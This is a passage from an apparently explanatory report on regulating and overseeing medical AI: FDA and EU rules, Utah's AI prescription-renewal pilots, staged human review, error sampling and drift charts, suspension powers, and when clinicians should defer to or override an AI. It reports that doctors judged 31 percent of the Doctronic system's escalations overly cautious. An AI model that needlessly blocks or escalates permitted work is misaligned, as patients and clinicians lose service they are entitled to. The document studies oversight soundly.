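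Congress has exempted some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among the conditions are that the software does not analyse medical images and that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The lung-scan system fails the first condition. The second comes close to the definition of deference, because software counts as a device if a doctor has to trust it without being able to check its reasons. But a doctor who is able to check may be too busy to do so. The FDA updated its guidance on these conditions in January 2026, and LaRocco and colleagues read the new version as placing autonomous agents under the agency's authority.

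On that reading, software that prescribes by itself needs the FDA's permission, and LaRocco and colleagues reported in June that no such service had it. Utah's pilot with Doctronic nevertheless covers renewals of 192 drugs. Doctronic regards its AI as practising medicine, which is regulated by the states. Bressman replies that under the FDA's guidance the AI is a device, and wrote in April that the agency had not commented publicly. In July Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Overseers elsewhere should not take the FDA's silence to mean that it has judged the system safe.

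### The European Union

European device law also starts from an intended purpose and a risk class, but Europe has no central agency like the FDA. Manufacturers of most diagnostic software apply to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the lower of two middle classes, and is in the highest class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A manufacturer can rely on data from an equivalent device, though under stricter conditions than for a 510(k).

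The EU's AI Act adds further requirements for AI devices that a notified body has to assess, which it classes as high-risk. They must have good training data, automatic records, human oversight and appropriate accuracy. These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year and, separately, leaving most of the requirements for medical devices to device law.

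Under the AI Act, as under the American change control plan, changes that a provider specifies at the first assessment don't trigger another assessment. The Act also requires most developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of what the model can and cannot do. The FDA is considering a voluntary approach, in which the developer of an underlying model could submit a confidential file for the agency to consult when another company builds a device on that model.

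## Extending deference in stages and withdrawing it

Approval or a licence lets a system start work, but the overseer still has to decide how closely to watch it and when to stop it. One approach, staged deference, is to have a person check every answer at first and fewer as the system's record of performance grows. Residency programmes similarly give trainees more independence one task at a time. Utah is trying staged deference with prescriptions and has published enough of its contracts and letters for outsiders to judge the design.

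### Utah's first prescribing pilot

In January 2026, the company Doctronic launched an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah, after the state agreed not to enforce some licensing rules against it. Patients prove their identity, photograph their pill bottle and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The AI checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

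The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces human review in three phases. The parties signed the agreement, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
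| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The contract supports neither of two differing press accounts of the later phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10 percent of cases in phase 2, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reports that they review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. In the state's own summary, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sampling begins only in phase 3, as it does in the contract.

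JD Supra's version would have been the better design. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, from cough medicine to blood thinners, so 250 patients works out to just over one per drug.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds. Utah set them for a later pilot with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98 percent of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97 percent would meet it about 13 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 99 percent would miss it about 11 percent of the time.

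### The first results

In May the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97 percent of cases. The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 percent of those escalations overly cautious.

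The 97 percent figure overstates how often doctors agreed with the system. A second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If second doctors had also reviewed the accepted renewals and questioned 5 percent of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 86 percent. But 91 percent may be close to the highest score any system could get. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another.

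The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask a patient on a blood thinner about unusual bruising, the doctor might approve a renewal that a more careful interview would have prevented. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to the medical board in June that agreement rates do not, "standing alone, establish that the tool is safe". It wants evaluators to count missed problems, medication errors and wrongly refused renewals, and to check whether some groups of patients fare worse.

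The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated after about three months that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. This is weak evidence about the AI alone, because a doctor had to approve each renewal and would probably have stopped the most dangerous ones.

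In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the pilot for having no plan to be independently evaluated. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The slides for the medical board mention it but give no findings, so the published agreement rates still depend on the company's own reviewers.

### Whether 250 cases are enough

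Suppose doctors had found no errors in the first 250 cases. By the rule of three, the error rate would then probably be below 1.2 percent. But the AI can wrongly renew a prescription only when it recommends a renewal. At the reported rate, it would do so in about 180 of the 250 cases. The upper bound on the share of renewals that are wrong is therefore about 1.7 percent, or about 3.3 percent if reviewers notice only half of the wrong ones. If ten of the 180 patients take a blood thinner, the bound for patients like them is 26 percent, even if reviewers notice every wrong renewal.

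An error rate of 1.7 percent might be acceptable for an antihistamine, since a wrong renewal rarely does much harm, but a wrong renewal of a blood thinner could contribute to a fatal bleed. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean 1,700 wrong renewals. Completing phase 2 without an error would lower the upper bound on the error rate to about 0.3 percent, but by then about 720 patients would have received prescriptions that no doctor had seen beforehand. A run of 250 cases is enough to expose a system that is often wrong, but not enough to justify removing the doctor from decisions where a rare mistake could kill someone.

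Small numbers suit Utah's acne pilot better. Nolla Health's AI, which came into use in October, examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Doctors approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that doctors then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and review a weekly sample from then on. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser instead says the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients.

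The difference hardly matters statistically. If there are no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 percent after 100 patients, 0.6 percent after 500 and 0.5 percent after 600. An overseer could reasonably accept those figures if the usual error is a cream that irritates the skin. But the first 100 patients may not include any pregnant women, for whom doctors avoid some acne treatments. Nolla reports testing more than 10,000 cases before the launch, which could help if enough of them involved such patients.

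### Learning from a doctor's corrections

A Google experiment tested a similar arrangement, in which a doctor has to approve the AI's work before the patient receives any advice. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Elahe Vedadi and colleagues used a version of AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text. They let it ask questions but not give individual medical advice. AMIE then drafted a summary, a diagnosis and a treatment plan, which a primary care doctor could edit before approving.

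The researchers ran 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and a separate group of primary care doctors did the same job as AMIE under the same restrictions. AMIE conducted better interviews and wrote better drafts than either group, and the final decisions, after the supervising doctors' changes, were also better. Supervision took less time than full consultations had in earlier research. The researchers acknowledged that the study probably underestimated the clinicians because it did not reproduce how they normally work.

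This is good evidence for using such a system with a supervising doctor, though it comes only from simulated cases. It doesn't establish what would happen without the doctor. An overseer can find that out by keeping every draft alongside the approved version and asking independent specialists what each uncorrected draft would have done to the patient. Suppose no patient is harmed, but doctors edit 40 of 250 drafts and specialists conclude that three of the edits prevented serious harm. Without supervision, the system would have caused serious harm in at least 1.2 percent of cases.

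### When to widen or narrow the scope

The overseer should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before the current one begins, and apply them separately to each kind of task. For example, renewals of drugs for high blood pressure might move to review after they are issued once independent doctors have checked 600 renewals and found no serious error, while renewals of blood thinners are still reviewed beforehand. The conditions should also limit the number of attempts, as a careful change control plan for a medical device does, so that a poor system can't be retested until it passes by luck.

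Narrowing the scope should take less evidence than widening it, because patients may come to harm while the overseer waits for more cases. Utah narrowed Doctronic's scope without waiting for a serious injury. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that the AI ask about bleeding, recent procedures and other risks before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots. If any answer is yes, the AI would pass the case to a doctor. Patients on these drugs would also see a doctor after about 90 days. The state's slides show that it has removed one drug.

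The same memorandum says the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also recommends requiring a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list. An overseer should therefore check each item in a system's scope rather than rely on a general description of the whole.

Scope also depends on what information the system has. The pharmacy database records which drugs a patient has collected, but not recent blood tests or a new diagnosis. The office considered making Doctronic obtain patients' medical records or give them a free telehealth appointment. It recommended only that the company encourage this, partly because pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without full records. That comparison is fair, but the office concedes that missing information matters most for chronic disease, which the pilot treats. A compromise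 would be to let the AI renew prescriptions on its own only for patients whose records it has, and to keep the others under prior review.

### Sampling when errors are rare

In phase 3, Doctronic's doctors will review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Whether that is enough depends on the number of renewals. If the AI makes 2,000 a month and ten are wrong, a random 5 percent sample has only a 40 percent chance of including any of the wrong ones, and a 10 percent sample has a 65 percent chance. The overseer should therefore set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

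Reviewers will find more errors for the same amount of work if they concentrate on the riskiest cases. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 renewals are for blood thinners and contain six errors, while the other 1,800 contain four. A random sample of 200 will contain one error on average. If reviewers check 150 blood-thinner renewals and 50 others, they will see between four and five on average.

The raw error rate in such a sample will overstate the rate for the whole service, so each case has to count for the number of renewals it represents. An error among the 150 counts as 1.33 errors (200/150), and an error among the 50 counts as 36 (1,800/50). One chance error among the 50 can therefore distort the estimate, but the overseer shouldn't drop those cases, because they may expose problems nobody expected.

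Reviewers also miss errors. The overseer can measure how often by adding fictitious unsafe renewals to their queue and blocking them from reaching a pharmacy. If reviewers catch 30 of 40, their detection rate is 75 percent, so finding six real errors in a month suggests that the reviewed cases contained about eight.

Some errors never appear in a transcript, such as a side effect the patient didn't mention. Doctronic must report harm that it "becomes aware" of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may not think to tell the company. Calling a random sample of patients a month later, or checking hospital records with their consent, would find cases that neither the AI nor the reviewers noticed.

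### Detecting drift

A system that has passed every stage can still drift, meaning that its error rate rises. One cause is a change in the patients. The first people to try an AI prescription service may be younger and more comfortable with technology than later users, and the Utah memorandum acknowledges an unknown bias in who chooses to take part. Another cause is a change in medical guidance, which can make a renewal that was right in January wrong in June.

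An overseer can use a cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, to detect a rise in the system's error rate. The chart keeps a running score, which can reveal a recent rise that a monthly average may hide and raises fewer false alarms than reacting to every error. The overseer chooses an acceptable error rate *p*₀ and an unacceptable one *p*₁. Each wrong answer adds ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) to the score, and each right answer adds ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)], which is slightly negative. The score never falls below zero, and the overseer investigates when it reaches a chosen limit.

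If the acceptable error rate is 1 percent and the unacceptable rate is 3 percent, an error adds about 1.10 to the running score and a correct answer subtracts about 0.02. With a limit of 3, three errors raise the alarm if no more than 14 correct answers come between the first and the last. If the true error rate rises to 3 percent, the alarm comes after about 190 reviewed cases on average. If it stays at 1 percent, a false alarm comes about once in every 2,800 cases. At 200 reviews a month, the overseer would usually notice the rise within about a month and investigate a false alarm about once every 14 months.

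Other signs appear sooner because they don't require a doctor's review. If the AI normally recommends renewal for 72 percent of 2,000 monthly requests, chance will rarely move that figure by more than two points. A jump to 76 percent means the patients, the software or both have changed. Reviewers can't tell from the jump whether the new decisions are wrong, but they can use it to decide when to look. The overseer can also send the system the same set of old requests every day. If the answers suddenly change, someone has probably altered the software.

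### When an update restarts the record

A performance record applies to the version of the system that produced it. Doctronic promises regular updates to the AI's clinical guidelines and safety settings in the proposal that forms part of its contract, but the contract has no rule for returning an updated system to an earlier phase. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of this kind of "scope creep," in which a seller may be able to change a tool substantially with less scrutiny once a customer has adopted it.

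The first results already give Doctronic a reason to make such a change. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many escalations overly cautious. These overly cautious escalations made up about 9 percent of all requests. If the AI began renewing them, roughly one renewal in nine would be a kind that the earlier version left to doctors. The change might also let through some requests that the AI had been right to escalate.

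An update should restart the record only for the decisions it could make worse. If every small fix meant restarting from the first patient, a company that updates its software monthly might never leave phase 1. A change that only blocks one more drug can take effect at once, provided doctors have time for the extra cases. A change that lets the AI approve more kinds of requests should send those kinds back to prior review. Replacing the underlying language model might change any decision, so the whole system should then return to phase 1.

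Before releasing an update, the company can run it on old requests and have doctors review each decision that differs from the previous version's. This is manageable if only 30 of 1,250 decisions change. But old transcripts contain only the answers to the old version's questions, so they won't show whether the new version would fail to ask about pregnancy, for example. To test that, the company needs new conversations with actors or supervised patients. It should also keep the previous version ready to restore.

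### Who can suspend the system

On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that each refill is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, so patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

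The state refused the next day, mainly because a doctor still reviewed every renewal before the pharmacy received it. It also said that other medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks. The first reason is sound for phase 1, as long as the reviews are careful, but it will no longer apply when phase 2 begins. The promise about benchmarks is also hard to enforce because the contract contains no numerical ones.

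The board can only advise. The contract lets the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy or Doctronic end the agreement at any time for any reason, but the office negotiated it and would have to admit its own mistake. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board, and board members helped develop the Nolla pilot. It would be safer still if a body that had no part in approving a system could order a temporary return to prior review.

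Doctronic's willingness to stop depends partly on who pays for harm. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office recommended deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla forbids such disclaimers from the start.

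Suspension can hurt patients too, because someone whose blood pressure tablets run out may not get a doctor's appointment for weeks. In most cases the overseer should return the system to prior review instead of switching it off, and the company must keep enough doctors available for that. Events such as a serious injury, an alarm on the drift chart, a missing monthly report or an undisclosed update should trigger the return automatically. Pharmacists and others who see problems first should also be able to request it. At present a pharmacist in the Doctronic pilot can send a single renewal to a doctor but cannot halt a series of bad ones. Before the AI works alone again, someone independent of the company should confirm the cause of the problem and test the fix on new cases.

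## How much weight to give the system's answer

Suppose the lung-scan system has passed its tests, done well under supervision and earned a better record than the hospital's radiologists. It may still disagree with one of them, as with the nodule that it rated 90 percent likely to be cancer and the radiologist thought harmless. She is less accurate, but her opinion is still evidence because she is a trained specialist. The hospital has to tell her whether to set that opinion aside or give it weight.

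### The case for setting one's own judgment aside

Preemptionism is the view that an authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea to explain political authority, and in 2012 Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. On Zagzebski's account, the radiologist can remember her own reasons but stops using them to decide what to believe, like a driver who stops at a red light without weighing how late he is.

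The main support for this view is the track-record argument, that mixing a weaker judgment into a stronger one lowers accuracy. Suppose the system answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the radiologist answers 80 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the system is right in 18, only she is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. If she always follows the system, she is right in 90 cases. If she instead keeps her own answer in a random half of their disagreements, she gains 4 cases and loses 9 on average, so she is right in 85.

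Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to choose green only 75 percent of the time, so they are right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Raz assumes that the person has "no other relevant information". That is true of someone who overrides at random. But suppose the radiologist can often tell when the system is wrong. If she overrides it in 8 of the 100 cases and is right in 6 of them, her accuracy rises to 94 percent. Lackey makes the same objection in general terms in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, arguing that following an authority except when you know it is wrong works better than always following it. Lackey adds that people need their own background knowledge to notice that advice is absurd, as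 when a doctor prescribes thousands of pills. Raz and Zagzebski allow people to stop treating such a doctor as an authority, but Lackey replies that deciding when to do so already involves weighing the advice against other evidence.

### The case for counting all the evidence

On the total evidence view, a person should treat an authority's answer as strong evidence and weigh it together with everything else they know. Lackey, Jäger and Katherine Dormandy have all defended versions of this view. To show why a person's own reasons can still matter, Jäger uses a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he may have had good reasons that the instructor had never considered.

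Dormandy argues that an authority's word and a person's own independent reason together support a belief better than the authority's word alone. Preemptionists reply that the authority has probably already considered that reason, so adding it would count it twice.

A hospital can check its records to see whether the radiologist's opinion adds anything to the system's score. Suppose it finds 1,000 nodules from past cases that the system scored at 90 percent, and 900 of them were cancer.

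| Radiologist's opinion of the same scan | Cancer | Harmless | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 810 | 40 | 95% |
| Nothing alarming | 90 | 60 | 60% |

If her opinion only repeated information the system had already used, both rows would show 90 percent. Her opinion adds information here, so a patient who hears "90 percent" regardless of it gets a less accurate figure than the hospital could provide.

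She still shouldn't override the system just because the nodule looks harmless to her. If a missed cancer still counts as much as 20 false alarms, a biopsy is justified when the chance of cancer is above about 5 percent, and here it is 60 percent. If she overrode the system in all 150 cases where she saw nothing alarming, she would spare 60 people a needless biopsy but miss 90 cancers.

Now suppose she finds a five-year-old scan from another hospital that shows the nodule at its present size. The system received only the new scan. If 40 of the harmless nodules and one of the cancers among the same 1,000 had also been stable for five years, the chance of cancer is 1 in 41, or 2.4 percent. She should cancel the biopsy and arrange a follow-up scan.

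Preemptionists can accommodate this case, though awkwardly. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann argue that when a layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's, the question falls outside the authority's domain. Jäger objects that an astronomer who predicts a visible comet would then lose authority over anyone who looks up and sees it. Total trust does not settle the matter either, because it compares the system's choice with the choice the radiologist would have made before seeing the system's answer.

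### Lange's rule for AI

Lange thinks the usual objections to preemptionism are stronger when the authority is an AI system. Users may assume that such an accurate system has already considered everything they know, and it may not show the hesitation that would warn them about a human expert. Lange therefore proposes that people defer to a qualified system by default, but withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds.

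| Ground for withholding deference | Example for the lung-scan system |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the validated domain | The patient is 14, and the tests covered only adults |
| There are signs of systematic bias or recurring error | An audit shows that the system often mistakes surgical scars for cancer |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | A panel of chest radiologists with an equally good record reads the scan as harmless |
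| The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider | An old scan shows that the nodule has not grown |

The radiologist can decline to defer to the system without reversing its answer. They could ask for another opinion or, as Lange suggests, give the system the missing evidence and see whether its answer changes.

Her bare impression that the nodule looks harmless meets one of these conditions only if she is about as accurate as the system on such scans. This is the right result for the biopsy decision. But Lange presents the rule as a total evidence view, and when none of the conditions is met, it comes close to preemptionism. Under the rule, she should defer even though her impression of the nodule lowered the chance of cancer from 90 to 60 percent. A hospital could follow Lange's rule when deciding on the biopsy and still tell the patient the more accurate figure of 60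 percent.

The grounds also need limits. Every system makes some errors repeatedly, and a determined doctor can nearly always think of something the system did not consider. Whether the rule helps therefore depends on how well people recognise the cases where it applies, which experiments need to measure.

### How people perform with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 measurements from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70 percent of people without it. But in the 171 measurements from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

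Their 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found a similar gain over people alone and a similar loss compared with the better of the two alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites one of its experiments, in which the AI alone was 73 percent accurate, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes two exceptions to the loss. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, and people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI.

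The size of the 2026 loss is uncertain. The estimate comes from only 54 experiments, which varied widely, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Comparing the team with whichever party scored higher also biases the result slightly against the team, because the higher score is partly luck. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

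Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, explain when a team can beat its AI system. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question, sees the system's answer and then decides. If she always keeps an answer they agree on, her final accuracy can differ from the system's only when she overrides it:

team accuracy − system accuracy = share of cases with a right override − share of cases with a wrong override

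The team beats the system only if more than half of its overrides are right. Campagner and colleagues applied their analysis to seven medical studies, including one in which 12 radiologists read knee scans and one in which 21 endoscopists judged videos of bowel growths.

| | Knee MRI | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Doctors with AI | 77% | 80% |
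| Overrides that were right | 202 of 440 (46%) | 954 of 1,205 (79%) |
| Right answers given up when the AI was wrong | 21 of 223 (9%) | 540 of 1,494 (36%) |

The endoscopists abandoned correct answers much more often than the radiologists did. They still benefited from the AI because they also accepted most of its corrections and usually had good reason when they overrode it.

Teams beat both the doctors and the AI in three of the seven studies, and in all three the doctors had been slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. In each of the four studies where the team did worse than the AI, doctors wrongly kept their own answer at least five times as often as they gave up a right one, so they would have done better by deferring more. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, but they seem to conflict with the paper's suggestion that a much stronger AI creates a "dominance trap",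 in which people rely on it too heavily to catch its mistakes. All four studies used simulated AI, however, and doctors may treat a system differently after working with it for months.

Trials with language models also give mixed results. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trair in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic cases with a custom version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85 percent accuracy when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 percent using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from either group. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinical studies, also found that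 clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone. The AI improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26 to 36 percent still had factual errors.

These results give some support to Emanuel and the Khoslas' argument that human review can make a good system's answers worse. But in experiments like these, the person and the system usually get the same case material, which is close to Raz's assumption that the person has no other relevant information. The results are therefore good evidence against overriding a stronger system after a second look at the same scan, but much weaker evidence on whether a doctor should override it after finding an old scan or examining the patient.

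### Automation bias and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's answer even when it is wrong. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with advice from a language model. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI. The trial had no group without AI, so it did not measure whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

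LaRocco and colleagues propose hiding the system's recommendation when the system has seen too few similar cases, so that the recommendation cannot sway the doctor. When the medical evidence is ambiguous, they would instead show the competing options. The 136 US clinicians they surveyed tended to prefer this approach, but the survey did not test whether it reduces their mistakes.

Doctors may also lose skills that they stop using. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found such growths 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload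 may explain part of the drop. There is still little direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, appraised only nine primary studies.

Lange argues that the total evidence view protects skill by keeping experts involved. The Polish result casts some doubt on this, because the endoscopists were involved in every procedure and their unaided performance still seems to have declined. A hospital that wants its radiologists to remain able to check the system should have them read some scans without it and score the results. Lackey's warning about authorities who lose their standing also applies, because someone who has stopped gathering their own evidence has little to fall back on if the system fails.

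### When members of the public ask

A patient using a chatbot at home usually knows less about medicine than the doctors in these trials, so the case for deferring to the chatbot might seem stronger. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use.

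When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

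Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, people began by giving the model only part of the necessary information. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, but participants often left it out of their answers. Copying down every suggestion would have roughly doubled their score. This is weak support for preemptionism, because only 34 percent of the suggested conditions were correct, so most of what they copied would have been wrong. Complete deference also could not have made up for symptoms that participants never mentioned.

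All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. A developer who claims they do should test them with real people. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the results were better than those with real people and only weakly related to them. An overseer should therefore weigh a chatbot's advice by how accurate it is when ordinary users describe their own symptoms.

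### What an override rule should require

The radiologist should record her own opinion before she sees the system's answer. Otherwise the hospital cannot tell whether she would have been right without it, or how often she abandons a right answer after seeing the system's. If she then overrides the system, she should give a reason that someone else can check, such as "an earlier scan shows no growth", rather than an impression such as "looks harmless to me".

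How strong a reason a doctor needs to override the system depends on which error the override risks. If one missed cancer again counts as much as 20 false alarms, cancelling a recommended biopsy does more good than harm only if the doctor is right more than 20 times in 21, or about 95 percent of the time. Ordering a biopsy the system did not recommend is worthwhile if the doctor is right more than once in 21 times. A hospital can therefore let doctors add a test on a reasonable suspicion but require specific evidence before they cancel one.

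The hospital also has to find out whether each override was right. A patient whose biopsy the radiologist cancels will have no biopsy result, so the hospital must arrange a later scan and record what it shows. It should then score each kind of reason separately. Suppose doctors cancel 100 biopsies in a year:

| Stated reason | Overrides | Turned out to be cancer | Net benefit, in false alarms avoided |
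|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier scan shows no growth | 60 | 1 | 59 − 20 = 39 |
| The nodule looks harmless | 40 | 12 | 28 − 240 = −212 |

Overall, the overrides did more harm than good, even though 87 percent of them were right. A hospital that looked only at the total might ban all overrides and lose the useful ones. It should stop accepting the second reason for overriding but keep collecting cases of the first. One cancer in 60 such cases is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 8 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 21, the hospital would need about 100 of these overrides with no more than one cancer among them.
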